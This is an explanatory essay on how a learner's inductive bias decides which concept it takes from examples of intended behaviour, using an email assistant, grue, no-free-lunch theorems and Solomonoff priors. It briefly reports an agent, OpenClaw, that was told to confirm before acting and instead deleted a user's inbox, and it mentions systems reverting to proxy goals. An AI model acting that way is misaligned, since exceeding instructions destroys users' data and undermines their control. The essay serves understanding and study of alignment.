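# How a Learner's Inductive Bias Decides What "Meant" Means When Intent Is Taught by Examples

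## What is left unspecified when a machine is taught intent by examples?

Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to favor some generalizations over others when all of them fit the examples it has seen. Any system that generalizes from examples has one, because the examples cover only a few of the cases it has to handle. This matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because developers often use examples to teach a system what they want. A developer who cannot define good behavior exactly can usually still give examples of it, but does not fully control which general rule the system learns from them.

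### "Do what I mean"

People have wanted machines to act on intent rather than literal input since at least the 1960s, when the programmer Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM ("do what I mean"), a package for the programming language Lisp. It corrected a user's mistakes automatically or after a brief check with the user. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a columnist who learned to program on a later Lisp machine recalls that typing DWIM after an error worked surprisingly often, presumably partly because a mistyped command has few plausible corrections.

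Telling a machine that is supposed to cure cancer to "do what I mean" doesn't specify which sense of "mean" applies. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, ranks several possibilities. At the lowest level, the system has no model of its users, who have to veto, plan by plan, the cures that would kill the patient. A somewhat better system has a general notion that people care about health. Better still is one that models what its users expect to happen and flags where its own forecast differs, or one that models their psychology well enough to guess why they asked. At the top, the system does what they would have asked for with more knowledge and better judgment. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, doubts that a unique intended thing always exists, because people have no explicit definition of a heap, what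 they call a heap shifts with context, and the same is true of what they call good. The problem arises even with a modest notion of meaning, the *intended concept*, which is the rule or category that the people who supplied the examples had in mind.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses some attempts to write that rule down instead of teaching it by examples. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a recognizer of happy faces, voices and body language, then building a powerful system to bring about whatever the recognizer scores as happiness. The highest score would come from enormous numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that mimic joy. Designers could require that the emotions come from real humans, and then forbid drugging the humans, but each restriction blocks one way of raising the score while the system continues to maximize it.

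Soares suggests teaching intent through labeled examples, as people already do for image recognition. Writing a formal criterion for a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible, but people can train a recognizer on labeled cats. He also floats a more ambitious version, which he calls "doubly indirect", in which a hand-coded learner would learn from labeled data how to do what its operators mean, including what "meant" means, how to model the operators, and how to act on their intentions.

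### Twenty deleted messages

Suppose an email assistant has the job of deleting mail that its owner does not want. The owner shows it 20 messages she deleted last month. All 20 are newsletters, and all 20 came from senders she has never answered. At least three rules fit:

- delete newsletters;
- delete mail from senders the owner has never answered;
- delete whatever the owner would approve deleting.

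Then the owner's bank writes, from an address she has never replied to, that someone has tried to use her card. The newsletter rule keeps this message because it is not a newsletter. The never-answered rule deletes it. The approval rule keeps it, on any reasonable guess about the owner. One yes-or-no decision cannot separate three rules, but a different message, such as a school newsletter announcing that the school is closed on Thursday, would separate the newsletter rule from the approval rule. The owner could have given the same 20 examples with any of the three rules in mind.

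Agents that can delete mail are already in use. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's safety and alignment director, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* points to context compaction, in which a long session fills the model's context window and the agent compresses the material to continue. This seems to be a different cause from the one behind the bank's warning, because OpenClaw did not follow an explicit instruction, while the assistant with 20 examples could faithfully follow the rule it learned and still delete the fraud warning.

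Each of the three rules is a *hypothesis*, a candidate rule that assigns an answer to every possible message. If one of the 20 newsletters came from a museum, the examples rule out "delete mail from shops". Every hypothesis that fits all 20 remains possible, including "delete all mail", because the owner showed no message that she kept. Even the approval rule has a close alternative. Steiner points out that the best possible explanation of human examples is "the things the humans would give as examples", and human error can make those differ from what the humans intended.

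The missing cases also tend to be ones people find too obvious to mention. Soares imagines designers who rate real scenes of human happiness high and scenes of pointless suffering low. They could easily forget to include a low-rated scene of a lifelike doll proclaiming its happiness. The mailbox owner likewise never thinks to include a fraud warning marked "keep".

In a machine learning folk tale, a classifier was trained to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden in them. It scored very well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. All the tank pictures had been taken on one day and all the pictures of empty woods on another, and the classifier had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The tanks were photographed on the cloudy day in Soares's version and on the sunny day in Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*. Soares calls the story a parable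 and Arbital calls it a fable, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

### What chooses the rule

Something other than the examples must determine which rule a learner adopts. Tom Mitchell made the classic argument for this in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined bias, as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A learner without bias can repeat the answers for the 20 messages, but it has no basis for deciding whether to delete the bank's warning, since some rules that fit those messages delete it and others keep it. Riddle (1999) writes in course notes on concept learning that a learner without prior assumptions about the target concept "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

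Riddle's notes also describe Candidate-Elimination, an algorithm that does generalize beyond its examples. It keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far and can classify a new case when all the remaining rules agree. It generalizes only because it assumes that the target concept is a conjunction, a list of features that must all be present. With a short list of email features, such as "is a newsletter" and "sender never answered", every conjunction that fits the 20 messages requires only features that all 20 share. All of these conjunctions therefore delete the next message that shares those features, and the algorithm has made an inductive leap. The conjunctions disagree about the bank's warning, so the algorithm cannot classify it. It never considers the approval rule, however many examples it gets, because no list of these features can express that rule.

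*Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner's procedure to one hypothesis rather than another that fits the examples equally well. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, because even reasonable expectations depend on one. The LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* gives the example of expecting the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen for a billion days in a row.

A *prior* is an inductive bias written as probabilities given to hypotheses before the learner sees any example. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the examples actually observed. Bayes' rule combines them:

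P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

Take some invented numbers. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 on the newsletter rule, 0.3 on the never-answered rule and 0.1 on the approval rule, and each rule predicts only whether a given message gets deleted. All three predict deletion for all 20 messages, so all three have a likelihood of 1, and after the examples the probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Another 2,000 unanswered newsletters that the owner was happy to lose would not move them. The assistant puts the probability that it should delete the bank's warning at 0.3, and keeps it. Swap the first two numbers and the probability is 0.6, so an assistant that acts on the likelier answer deletes the warning. The owner and her examples are the same in both cases. (Likelihoods do not have to tie like this. A learner that also models how the owner came to pick these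 20 messages may find them more probable under one rule than under another.)

The most common bias is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, and which one is simplest depends on the language, according to *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias toward hypotheses with short descriptions in a stated language. If the mail software tags newsletters, the newsletter rule is a single test. If it instead stores a count of replies for each sender, the never-answered rule is a single test, and "newsletter" might take a page of conditions about layout and unsubscribe links. The approval rule looks very long because it involves a description of a person, unless the learner already has such a description and can refer to it briefly. In Steiner's example, some gesturing and broken Latin are enough to get an ancient Roman to sort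 horses from other things, because his brain already has a short label for horses. Potassium-40 would take a long lesson, although it is not very complicated physically.

The choice of rule hardly affects the results while new mail resembles last month's. It matters after a *distribution shift*, when the cases a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on. If the owner changes jobs, her inbox fills with messages from colleagues she has not answered yet, and the never-answered rule deletes the first message from each of them. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a person who logs how energetic she feels for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The curve is decent between the logged points, but beyond them it falls forever, while real energy goes up and down. No amount of extra data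 fixes this, because nearly every curve the method can produce keeps rising or falling outside the data.

### Asking the owner

An assistant that noticed the ambiguity could ask about it. The first of the eight research topics in Taylor et al. (2016) is inductive ambiguity identification, which means training systems to detect and report cases whose classification the training data leave badly underdetermined.

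Ordinary methods of querying may miss the ambiguity that matters. In Arbital's account of the tank story, a system that had settled on brightness would ask about images of middling brightness. The user, unaware of the problem, would answer "not tanks" each time, and the system would learn a more precise version of the wrong rule. An assistant that had settled on the never-answered rule might likewise ask about senders the owner has answered once, or only years ago, and never ask about banks. Soares worries about the opposite failure, in which a system spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. To ask a useful question, a learner already needs some sense of which alternatives a person might plausibly have meant, and that sense is itself a bias close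 to the owner's own.

### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that induction is the bottleneck. He argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say when shown two proposed classifications of a new image, so the problem seems to be motivation. He has a point, since a capable language model, asked whether the owner wants her bank's fraud warnings deleted, would very likely answer no.

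Which concept a system learns is a separate question from whether it is motivated to act on that concept. Soares insists on this distinction, noting that people understand that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction, yet don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* agrees that goals guide action and differ from knowledge, but argues that a machine's understanding of what people mean also points to a promising approach that alignment researchers are overlooking.

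The two questions merge when training on examples sets the goal. Suppose the 20 messages train the assistant's deleting behavior. The assistant may have an excellent model of its owner, but that model will keep it from deleting the bank's warning only if training has made its deletions depend on the model. The never-answered rule fits the messages just as well without using the model. The learner's inductive bias about goals therefore decides which of the two governs the assistant's behavior. A reply to Christiano on the same Arbital page makes the related point that a designer who relies on induction to teach a system what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", cannot treat that problem as already solved each time a basic induction comes up. The next commenter accepts this and adds that easier, earlier inferences can guide harder ones, provided someone has thought carefully about how the bootstrapping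 works and how far to trust its lowest levels.

Examples of intended behavior specify what a system should do in the cases they cover. The system's inductive bias determines how it generalizes to all other cases, so a system that learns "do what I mean" from examples will do what its designers meant only as far as its bias favors the generalization they had in mind.

Little of this is controversial. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the premise that infinitely many functions can match a training set and diverge elsewhere. It attributes a modern network's bias to design choices such as the optimizer, the architecture and the order of the training material. Teaching by example can still work. Cat recognizers recognize cats that nobody labeled, so some learners have a bias that suits some human concepts, and designers may be able to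 shape that bias on purpose. Whether the learners people build generalize as people intend is an empirical question, and AISI considers it open. Its list of problems includes when networks that appear aligned on their training data fail to stay aligned in new situations, for example by reverting to proxy goals, and how much of the outcome depends on the random numbers a network starts from.

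## Why can no finite set of examples settle which concept was meant?

*Underdetermination* is the situation in which several hypotheses fit all the examples and disagree about other cases. The email assistant is in that situation after 20 deleted newsletters. The general argument is that any learner taught by examples is in it too:

1. The examples cover only some of the cases the system will have to decide.
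2. For any such set of examples, at least two hypotheses fit all of them and disagree about a case outside the set.
3. Examples favor one hypothesis over another only by being more probable under it.
4. The system has to do something in the cases outside the set.
5. So where the fitting hypotheses make the examples equally probable, something other than the examples decides what the system does. That something is its inductive bias.

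The conclusion doesn't establish whether the bias is a good one. Each premise also has exceptions, most of which can be seen in a very small mailbox.

### Eight kinds of message

Suppose the assistant can see only three yes/no facts about a message: whether it is a newsletter, whether the owner has ever answered the sender, and whether it is urgent. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of message. A rule marks each kind "delete" or "keep", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The owner labels five of the eight kinds.

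| Kind of message | Owner's label | "Delete newsletters" | "Delete newsletters that are not urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, never answered, not urgent | delete | delete | delete |
| Newsletter, answered, not urgent | delete | delete | delete |
| Other mail, never answered, not urgent | keep | keep | keep |
| Other mail, answered, not urgent | keep | keep | keep |
| Other mail, answered, urgent | keep | keep | keep |
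| Newsletter, never answered, urgent (the school closure) | none | delete | keep |
| Newsletter, answered, urgent | none | delete | keep |
| Other mail, never answered, urgent (the bank's warning) | none | keep | keep |

Each label halves the number of rules consistent with the examples, from 256 to 128 and eventually to 8. The never-answered rule is ruled out because the owner deleted a newsletter from a sender she had answered. The eight remaining rules are the 2 × 2 × 2 ways of marking the three unlabeled kinds, so for each kind, including the bank's warning, four rules delete it and four keep it. If the owner then labels the bank's warning "keep", four rules remain, of which two delete the school newsletter and two keep it.

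A bit is the information in an answer that halves the remaining possibilities, so picking one rule out of 256 takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The five labels supply 5 bits, and the bias has to supply the other 3. If none of the original 20 messages was urgent, they are all the same kind of message, so together they supply only 1 bit and leave 128 possible rules, 64 of which delete the bank's warning.

A bias can easily supply missing bits. Suppose the assistant considers only conjunctions, as Candidate-Elimination does, and "not urgent" counts as a feature. Only two of the eight surviving rules are conjunctions, the two in the table, so the restriction has supplied 2 of the 3 missing bits. Both rules keep the bank's warning, but the school newsletter is still undecided.

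If the owner labels all eight kinds of message, none is left undecided. Exhaustive labeling works well for very small problems, but each additional yes/no fact doubles the number of kinds. Real messages differ in far more than 20 ways, but even 20 facts produce 1,048,576 kinds, and labeling a million of them would leave 48,576 undecided.

The system also can't avoid the problem by holding back whenever the surviving rules disagree. With all 256 rules in play, the survivors disagree about every unlabeled kind of message, so the assistant would act only on the kinds it had labels for. Even holding back is a choice, because an assistant that declines to delete a message has in effect kept it.

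### Measuring the missing bits

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, turned this subtraction into a general measure. They take all the hypotheses that fit the training data and ask what share of them also does well on the test cases:

missing information = −log₂ (share of the fitting hypotheses that generalize)

In the mailbox example, only one of the eight rules is good enough, so the share is 1/8, which gives 3 bits. If the owner tolerates one mistake among the three unlabeled kinds, four of the eight rules are good enough and the figure falls to 1 bit. The definition allows the test cases to come from a different distribution than the training cases, as when an assistant's owner changes jobs.

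For image recognition, Boopathy and colleagues considered every function that varies no faster than a set limit and treated them all as equally probable in advance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, they estimated the missing information at about 10⁴¹ bits. Increasing the training data by many orders of magnitude hardly changed the scale of that number. Their explanation is that without a strong bias, a training example gives information only about inputs close to it, while a bias can constrain the function everywhere at once.

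The figure of 10⁴¹ is rough, because it comes from a string of approximations to an upper bound, and the researchers say they did not design the measure for precision. It also depends heavily on which hypotheses are considered. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) estimated the quantity more directly in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*. They trained many networks of one nine-layer design from different random starting points, fitted a curve to the spread of their test errors, and used it to estimate how rare a network with the desired error would be. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they got 37.6 bits. The same calculation over a much broader family of smooth functions gave 2,568 bits, and the earlier upper bound had been 1.48 × 10¹⁶. For small color photographs, the two new figures were 327.3 and 2,670 bits.

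So the number of bits a task lacks is not fixed. Someone who decides to use a neural network has supplied a good deal of bias before choosing anything else about it. The measure also counts only narrowing toward hypotheses that do well on the test, so a learner with a very strong preference for the wrong rule scores zero. Someone still has to label the test cases according to the intended concept.

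### Why a good fit cannot break the tie

Counting treats all the surviving rules alike. A learner with a prior does not, and for that learner Bayes' rule shows what the examples can and cannot change. Write E for the examples and h₁ and h₂ for two hypotheses. The rule gives P(h₁ | E) = P(E | h₁) P(h₁) / P(E), and likewise for h₂. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

P(h₁ | E) / P(h₂ | E) = [P(E | h₁) / P(E | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

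If both hypotheses give the examples the same likelihood, the first factor on the right is 1. The odds after the examples then equal the odds before them, however many examples there are.

That is why ordinary newsletters in the earlier example left the newsletter, never-answered and approval rules at their starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The same is true if the owner labels some mail by mistake. If she mislabels 5% of it, each deleted newsletter has a likelihood of 0.95 under all three rules, so the likelihood ratio between any two rules is still 1.

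Now she keeps one school newsletter about a closure, from a sender she has never answered. The likelihood of that is 0.95 under the approval rule and 0.05 under each of the other two. The probability of the approval rule rises from 0.1 to about 0.68, and a second such message raises it to about 0.98, which 2,000 ordinary newsletters could not do.

A learner that also models how the owner picked her examples may be able to break the tie between concepts that fit them, in favor of a narrower one. If the tie remains, only the prior decides between the concepts, and the prior may not be sensible. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) shows that, for learners that prefer short descriptions, the choice of description language can put any finite set of surviving hypotheses in any order, whatever the data.

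### Grue, ducklings and free lunches

There are well-known results against using "continue the pattern", "go by similarity" or "use the method that works best in general" as a neutral principle for picking the rule.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* for an object that is green and observed before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2037 will be green and the second that it will be blue. In the mailbox example, the equivalent of grue is a rule to delete newsletters until the end of the year, then keep them and delete everything else.

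Grue looks rigged because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by adding *bleen*, which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if observed before 2036, and otherwise bleen", so for that person green would be the word that depends on a date. The philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that one can see that a thing is green without knowing the date, which is not true of grue. That is a decent reason to prefer green, but people bring it to the emeralds rather than learning it from them. Goodman shows that "continue the pattern" yields no prediction until somebody settles which predicates count, and he assumes that logic alone does not settle it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) write in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that even a person guaranteed that induction is justified would not yet know how to do it.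 Goodman thought that green wins because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it successfully in past predictions. Entrenchment is a bias that people share because they share a history, and a machine has it only if its design or training supplies it.

A learner that classifies a new message by its similarity to the labeled ones also needs a bias, as Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem showed in 1969. Suppose every possible grouping of the eight kinds of message counts as a property, which makes 256 groups. Any two different kinds are both inside 64 of the groups and both outside another 64, and exactly one is inside each of the remaining 128. The bank's warning therefore resembles a routine newsletter exactly as much as it resembles an urgent note from a colleague. (An ugly duckling is likewise as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.) The theorem assumes a finite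 number of objects and gives every grouping equal weight. People instead count "urgent" and ignore "either urgent or a newsletter but not both", and that selection makes some messages more alike than others.

Whatever the assistant decides about the three unlabeled kinds, it gets all three right under one of the eight surviving rules, makes one mistake under three of them, two mistakes under another three, and three mistakes under the last. On average it is wrong half the time. An assistant that deliberately did the opposite of what its training suggested would have the same average. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem shows that this holds in general. Averaged evenly over all possible ways the world could label things, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training set. Cullen Schaffer published his own version of the theorem in 1994. Wolpert concluded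 that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, although he added that he was not claiming this about practice.

Wolpert's result depends mostly on giving equal weight to every labeling, which amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a coin flip, whatever has come before. Critics in the 1990s pointed out that this assumption makes learning impossible, so it is no surprise that no method succeeds. Wolpert replied that anyone who believes the world is more favorable to learning has to show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof was his, and that he never justified the equal weighting. They seem right, especially when the thing to learn is somebody's intention, since an owner who wants mail deleted at random is not worth planning for.

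Without the even average, a weaker statement still holds. Any algorithm that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, a learner that has seen no more than half of the possible cases faces some situation in which its expected error is above a quarter, while another learner makes no errors. In the mailbox example, an assistant that settles on "delete newsletters" after the five labels fails an owner who wants to hear about school closures. One that settles on the non-urgent version fails an owner without children who finds those notices a nuisance. The weaker statement is enough for the argument about intent, because the labels can't settle which concept was meant if two plausible owners who want different things would give the same ones.

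### Would more examples help?

More examples help when they include cases on which the rival rules differ. The two school newsletters above settled the matter almost completely. The rarer such cases are, the longer they take to turn up by chance. If a fraction δ of the owner's mail separates two rules, then n messages drawn at random include none of it with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. If that fraction is one message in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 misses every such message with probability about 0.82, and the owner would need roughly 30,000 labeled messages for a 95% chance of including at least one.

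If δ is zero, the probability of missing is 1 for every n. This happens when an owner's separating messages begin only after she changes jobs. No amount of last month's mail would contain one, so the assistant could score perfectly on it with either rule.

Instead of sampling at random, designers can look for cases where the intended rule and a rival disagree. One well-chosen label can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones. But they have to think of the rival first, or at least of the kind of message it would get wrong.

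### What learning theory guarantees

A more technical objection is that statistical learning theory proves that learning from examples works. It does, and the theorems are sound. The basic method is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing, from some class of rules, the one with the fewest errors on the training sample. For a finite class F and n examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the standard result: the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

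√( ln |F| / 2n )

For the mailbox, with its 256 rules and 2,000 labeled messages, the bound is about 0.037. The assistant's expected error is therefore within four percentage points of the best possible, even though the class excludes no rules. But this error is an average over mail from the same source as the training sample. If urgent messages almost never arrive, deleting every one of them adds almost nothing to the average, so the assistant can satisfy the bound and still delete the fraud warning.

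In larger problems, the class of rules must also be small. With 20 yes/no facts and every possible rule allowed, the same formula gives a bound of 13.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the assistant considers only conjunctions, about 3.5 billion rules remain and the bound drops to 0.074. This bound is meaningful because the assistant ruled out almost every rule in advance. However, it guarantees only that the assistant's rule will be close to the best conjunction. If the owner meant something other than a conjunction, even the best conjunction may be poor, in which case the assistant's rule will be poor too.

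Sterkenburg and Grünwald use results like this to explain how learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems can both be true. Wolpert's theorem treats a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone, but many standard algorithms also take a *model*, meaning a class of rules or a prior that somebody has to specify. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to its model. Given the same class, the method that picks the rule with the fewest training errors tends toward the best rule in the class, while the method that picks the rule with the most errors tends toward the worst, so it would be odd to call the two equally justified.

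This leaves the model unjustified. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states explicitly that no inductive model has an absolute justification, one that would hold in every situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking for reasons for the model leads back to earlier assumptions and eventually to the ordinary problem of induction. They also admit that deep learning fits their account badly, because it is hard to say where the method stops and the model begins. Designers can at least read what they have assumed about the owner from a list of conjunctions, but they can't do so from a large network, because the assumption is spread over the architecture, the training procedure and the data.

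### What may fill the gap

Some philosophers have concluded that values must determine the answer when the data do not. Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan have each argued that underdetermination makes machine learning algorithms inherently value-laden, and Dotan bases her argument on the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks the inference is too quick. Beliefs about the subject can also fill a gap in the evidence. Someone who learns that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form may conclude that all samples do, because they believe that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form.

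Sterkenburg's main example is the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. They designed it to apply the same detector for a local feature, such as the end of a stroke, everywhere in the image. They chose this bias because they believed that a feature useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in another. They also picked an error measure that was convenient to optimize, and theorists assume that training and test cases come from one distribution partly because it makes the mathematics tractable. Sterkenburg thinks that such choices always rest on both convenience and beliefs about the problem, and that it helps to distinguish the two.

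The same distinction applies to the email assistant, except that its bias about which mail to delete is right or wrong about what its owner wants, rather than about how people write digits. Even a purely factual belief that fills the gap left by the examples is therefore a belief about her values. If the designers chose conjunctions because they are fast to search, they may not have considered whether she wants to know that the school is closed on Thursday, but the assistant will still decide that for her.

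## Does a preference for simplicity pick out one concept?

People often respond to grue by saying that green is simpler, and that a sensible learner should prefer the simplest rule that fits its examples, a principle known as Occam's razor. If some rules were shorter than others in every language, an email assistant and its owner could share a bias without sharing a history. The most ambitious attempt to define simplicity independently of language is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it solves the problem of induction.

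### Counting the bits in a rule

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A few words describe the first number completely. The shortest complete description of the second is almost certainly the number itself. To turn this into a measure, Andrey Kolmogorov used computer programs as the descriptions. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer if its program includes instructions for doing so. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object x on a chosen universal computer U:

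K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A rule for sorting mail has a Kolmogorov complexity too, because someone could write it as a program that reads a message and prints "delete" or "keep".

The *Solomonoff prior* gives a program of length L the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The prior weight of observing a string x is the sum over all the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out copies that differ only in unused bits at the end:

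M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

To predict the next bit, the learner compares M for the two ways of continuing the string.

The preference for short programs follows from the seemingly neutral assumption that all 2^ℓ programs of some very large length ℓ are equally probable. A program that needs only L bits leaves the other ℓ − L bits free, so 2^(ℓ−L) of these programs are padded copies of it. Their total probability is 2^(ℓ−L) / 2^ℓ = 2^−L. Short programs are more probable because they have more copies, but every program has some probability, however long it is.

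Solomonoff also proved that this learner converges on the truth whenever its data come from a computable source, meaning a process whose outputs or probabilities some program can calculate. The learner predicts a bit, sees the right answer, predicts the next, and so on. If the source involves no chance, then the probabilities it gives to wrong answers add up, over the whole infinite sequence, to at most

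K(source) × ln 2

For a source with a 100-bit program, that total is about 69. An infinite series of errors has a finite total only if the errors shrink toward zero, so the learner eventually predicts almost perfectly. A similar bound covers sources that involve chance. No other method in this report has a guarantee that assumes so little about the world.

All of this depends on the choice of U, but apparently not by much. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

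|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that U can run any of V's programs with an interpreter for V in front. The interpreter is the same length whatever program follows it, so it adds a fixed number of bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python. The lengths of a string's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. The constant may be large, but it doesn't matter for strings that are long enough.

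### Green and grue in two languages

Suppose a language has "green" and "blue" as basic words that cost 3 bits each, and that it takes another 9 bits to say "if observed before 2036, otherwise". "Green" then costs 3 bits. "Grue" has to be spelled out as "green if observed before 2036, otherwise blue", which costs 3 + 9 + 3 = 15 bits. The prior odds are

2^−3 / 2^−15 = 2^12 = 4,096 to 1 in favor of green.

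Emeralds found before 2036 do not change these odds. If these are the only two hypotheses, the learner puts the probability that an emerald dug up in 2037 is green at 0.9998.

Now suppose that a second learner's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", at 3 bits each. "Green" now takes 15 bits, because its description has to mention the date. The odds are 4,096 to 1 in favor of grue. The second learner is just as sure that the emerald will be blue, even though both learners have seen the same emeralds and prefer the shortest description.

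The invariance theorem holds here. The two languages disagree by 12 bits about each hypothesis, so the constant c is at least 12. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) works out that if two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, the prior weight of a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. The same limit applies to the odds between two hypotheses. With c = 12, the limit is about 16.8 million, which is exactly the factor by which the odds changed between the two languages, from 4,096 to 1 for green to 4,096 to 1 against.

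Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same argument about universal computers. On a "natural" computer, a string of only zeros has a shorter program than a string that switches from zeros to ones after the tenth digit. The order is reversed on a "gruesome" computer, because program length depends on which operations the computer treats as basic. Neth credits the point to Goodman.

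### What the constant permits

The theorem fixes two computers first and then covers all objects. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that if two computers are fixed first, the complexities per bit of a sequence converge as the sequence gets longer. But if someone starts with a particular sequence and then picks two computers, the difference between its complexities can be "literally anything". A designer is in the second situation, because they have a finite set of examples before they choose a computer.

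In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how to build a universal computer that gives a random string a high probability. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write down the result as a string s. An ordinary universal computer gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. We can build a second computer that prints s if its input is the single bit 0, and that runs a program for the first computer if its input is a 1 followed by that program. It is still universal, because it can run every program the first one could with one extra bit of input, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

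The same trick works on hypotheses. If grue gets the one-bit program 0 and every other program starts with twenty 1s, green takes 23 bits, and the odds are 2^22, or about 4.2 million, to 1 in favor of grue. Adding more 1s can make the odds arbitrarily large. Muhlstein's more general result is that a choice of language can put the surviving hypotheses in any order.

The reassurance about long strings doesn't help, because the hypotheses being compared fit the data equally well. A complete description of the data consists of a hypothesis plus the bits needed to record the cases it gets wrong. Green and grue both get every emerald before 2036 right, so a million more emeralds add the same amount to both descriptions. The odds depend on the 12-bit difference between the descriptions, which stays the same even as it becomes a tiny share of the total length. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation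 of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) adds that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that the theorem gives no information about how quickly the values converge.

The usual defense is that the two learners will eventually agree, which is true. The second learner's bound on total error for a green world is 15 × ln 2, or about 10.4, compared with 2.1 for the first. The correction is fast once separating cases arrive. If observers record 5% of colors wrongly, each green emerald found after the date multiplies the odds for green by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and three of them outweigh a prior of 4,096 to 1 against green. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, and anyone who had to bet in 2035 had to do so before seeing the first emeralds of 2036. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for a short sequence one can choose a computer that predicts any continuation. Neth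 accepts the long-run result but points out that it gives no reason to expect green after a finite number of green emeralds.

The long-run defense also assumes an ideal learner, since no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. Real systems would have to use approximations, which Neth argues may not converge. For any computable prior, someone can write a program that generates a sequence by computing what the prior predicts next and outputting the opposite. The prior gives that sequence probability zero. If two approximations give probability zero to different sequences, shared evidence is not guaranteed to bring them into agreement and may even push them toward complete disagreement.

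An email assistant also acts on its predictions, which weakens the guarantee further. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior of this type to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For an arbitrary computable policy, Leike and Hutter built a prior that gives high weight to a world in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. That world looks like an ordinary one as long as the agent follows the policy, so the agent never gets evidence against it. The agent therefore departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI, although extra exploration can reduce the problem. An assistant with a similar prior about unanswered senders would delete all their mail and never find out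 what happens when it keeps some.

### What simplicity adds to the guarantee

In his chapter, Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's method even in theory. Given any prior, one can assign a hypothesis of probability P a description of −log₂ P bits, so that the most probable hypothesis has the shortest description. In his account, a hypothesis is therefore simple only relative to a way of describing things, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution.

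The assistant that began with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the newsletter, never-answered and approval rules gives them description lengths of 0.74, 1.74 and 3.32 bits. It follows Occam's razor perfectly in a language where the newsletter rule is shortest. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the never-answered rule becomes the shortest, and the assistant deletes the bank's warning while still following Occam's razor perfectly. A developer told to build in a preference for simple rules could therefore build either assistant.

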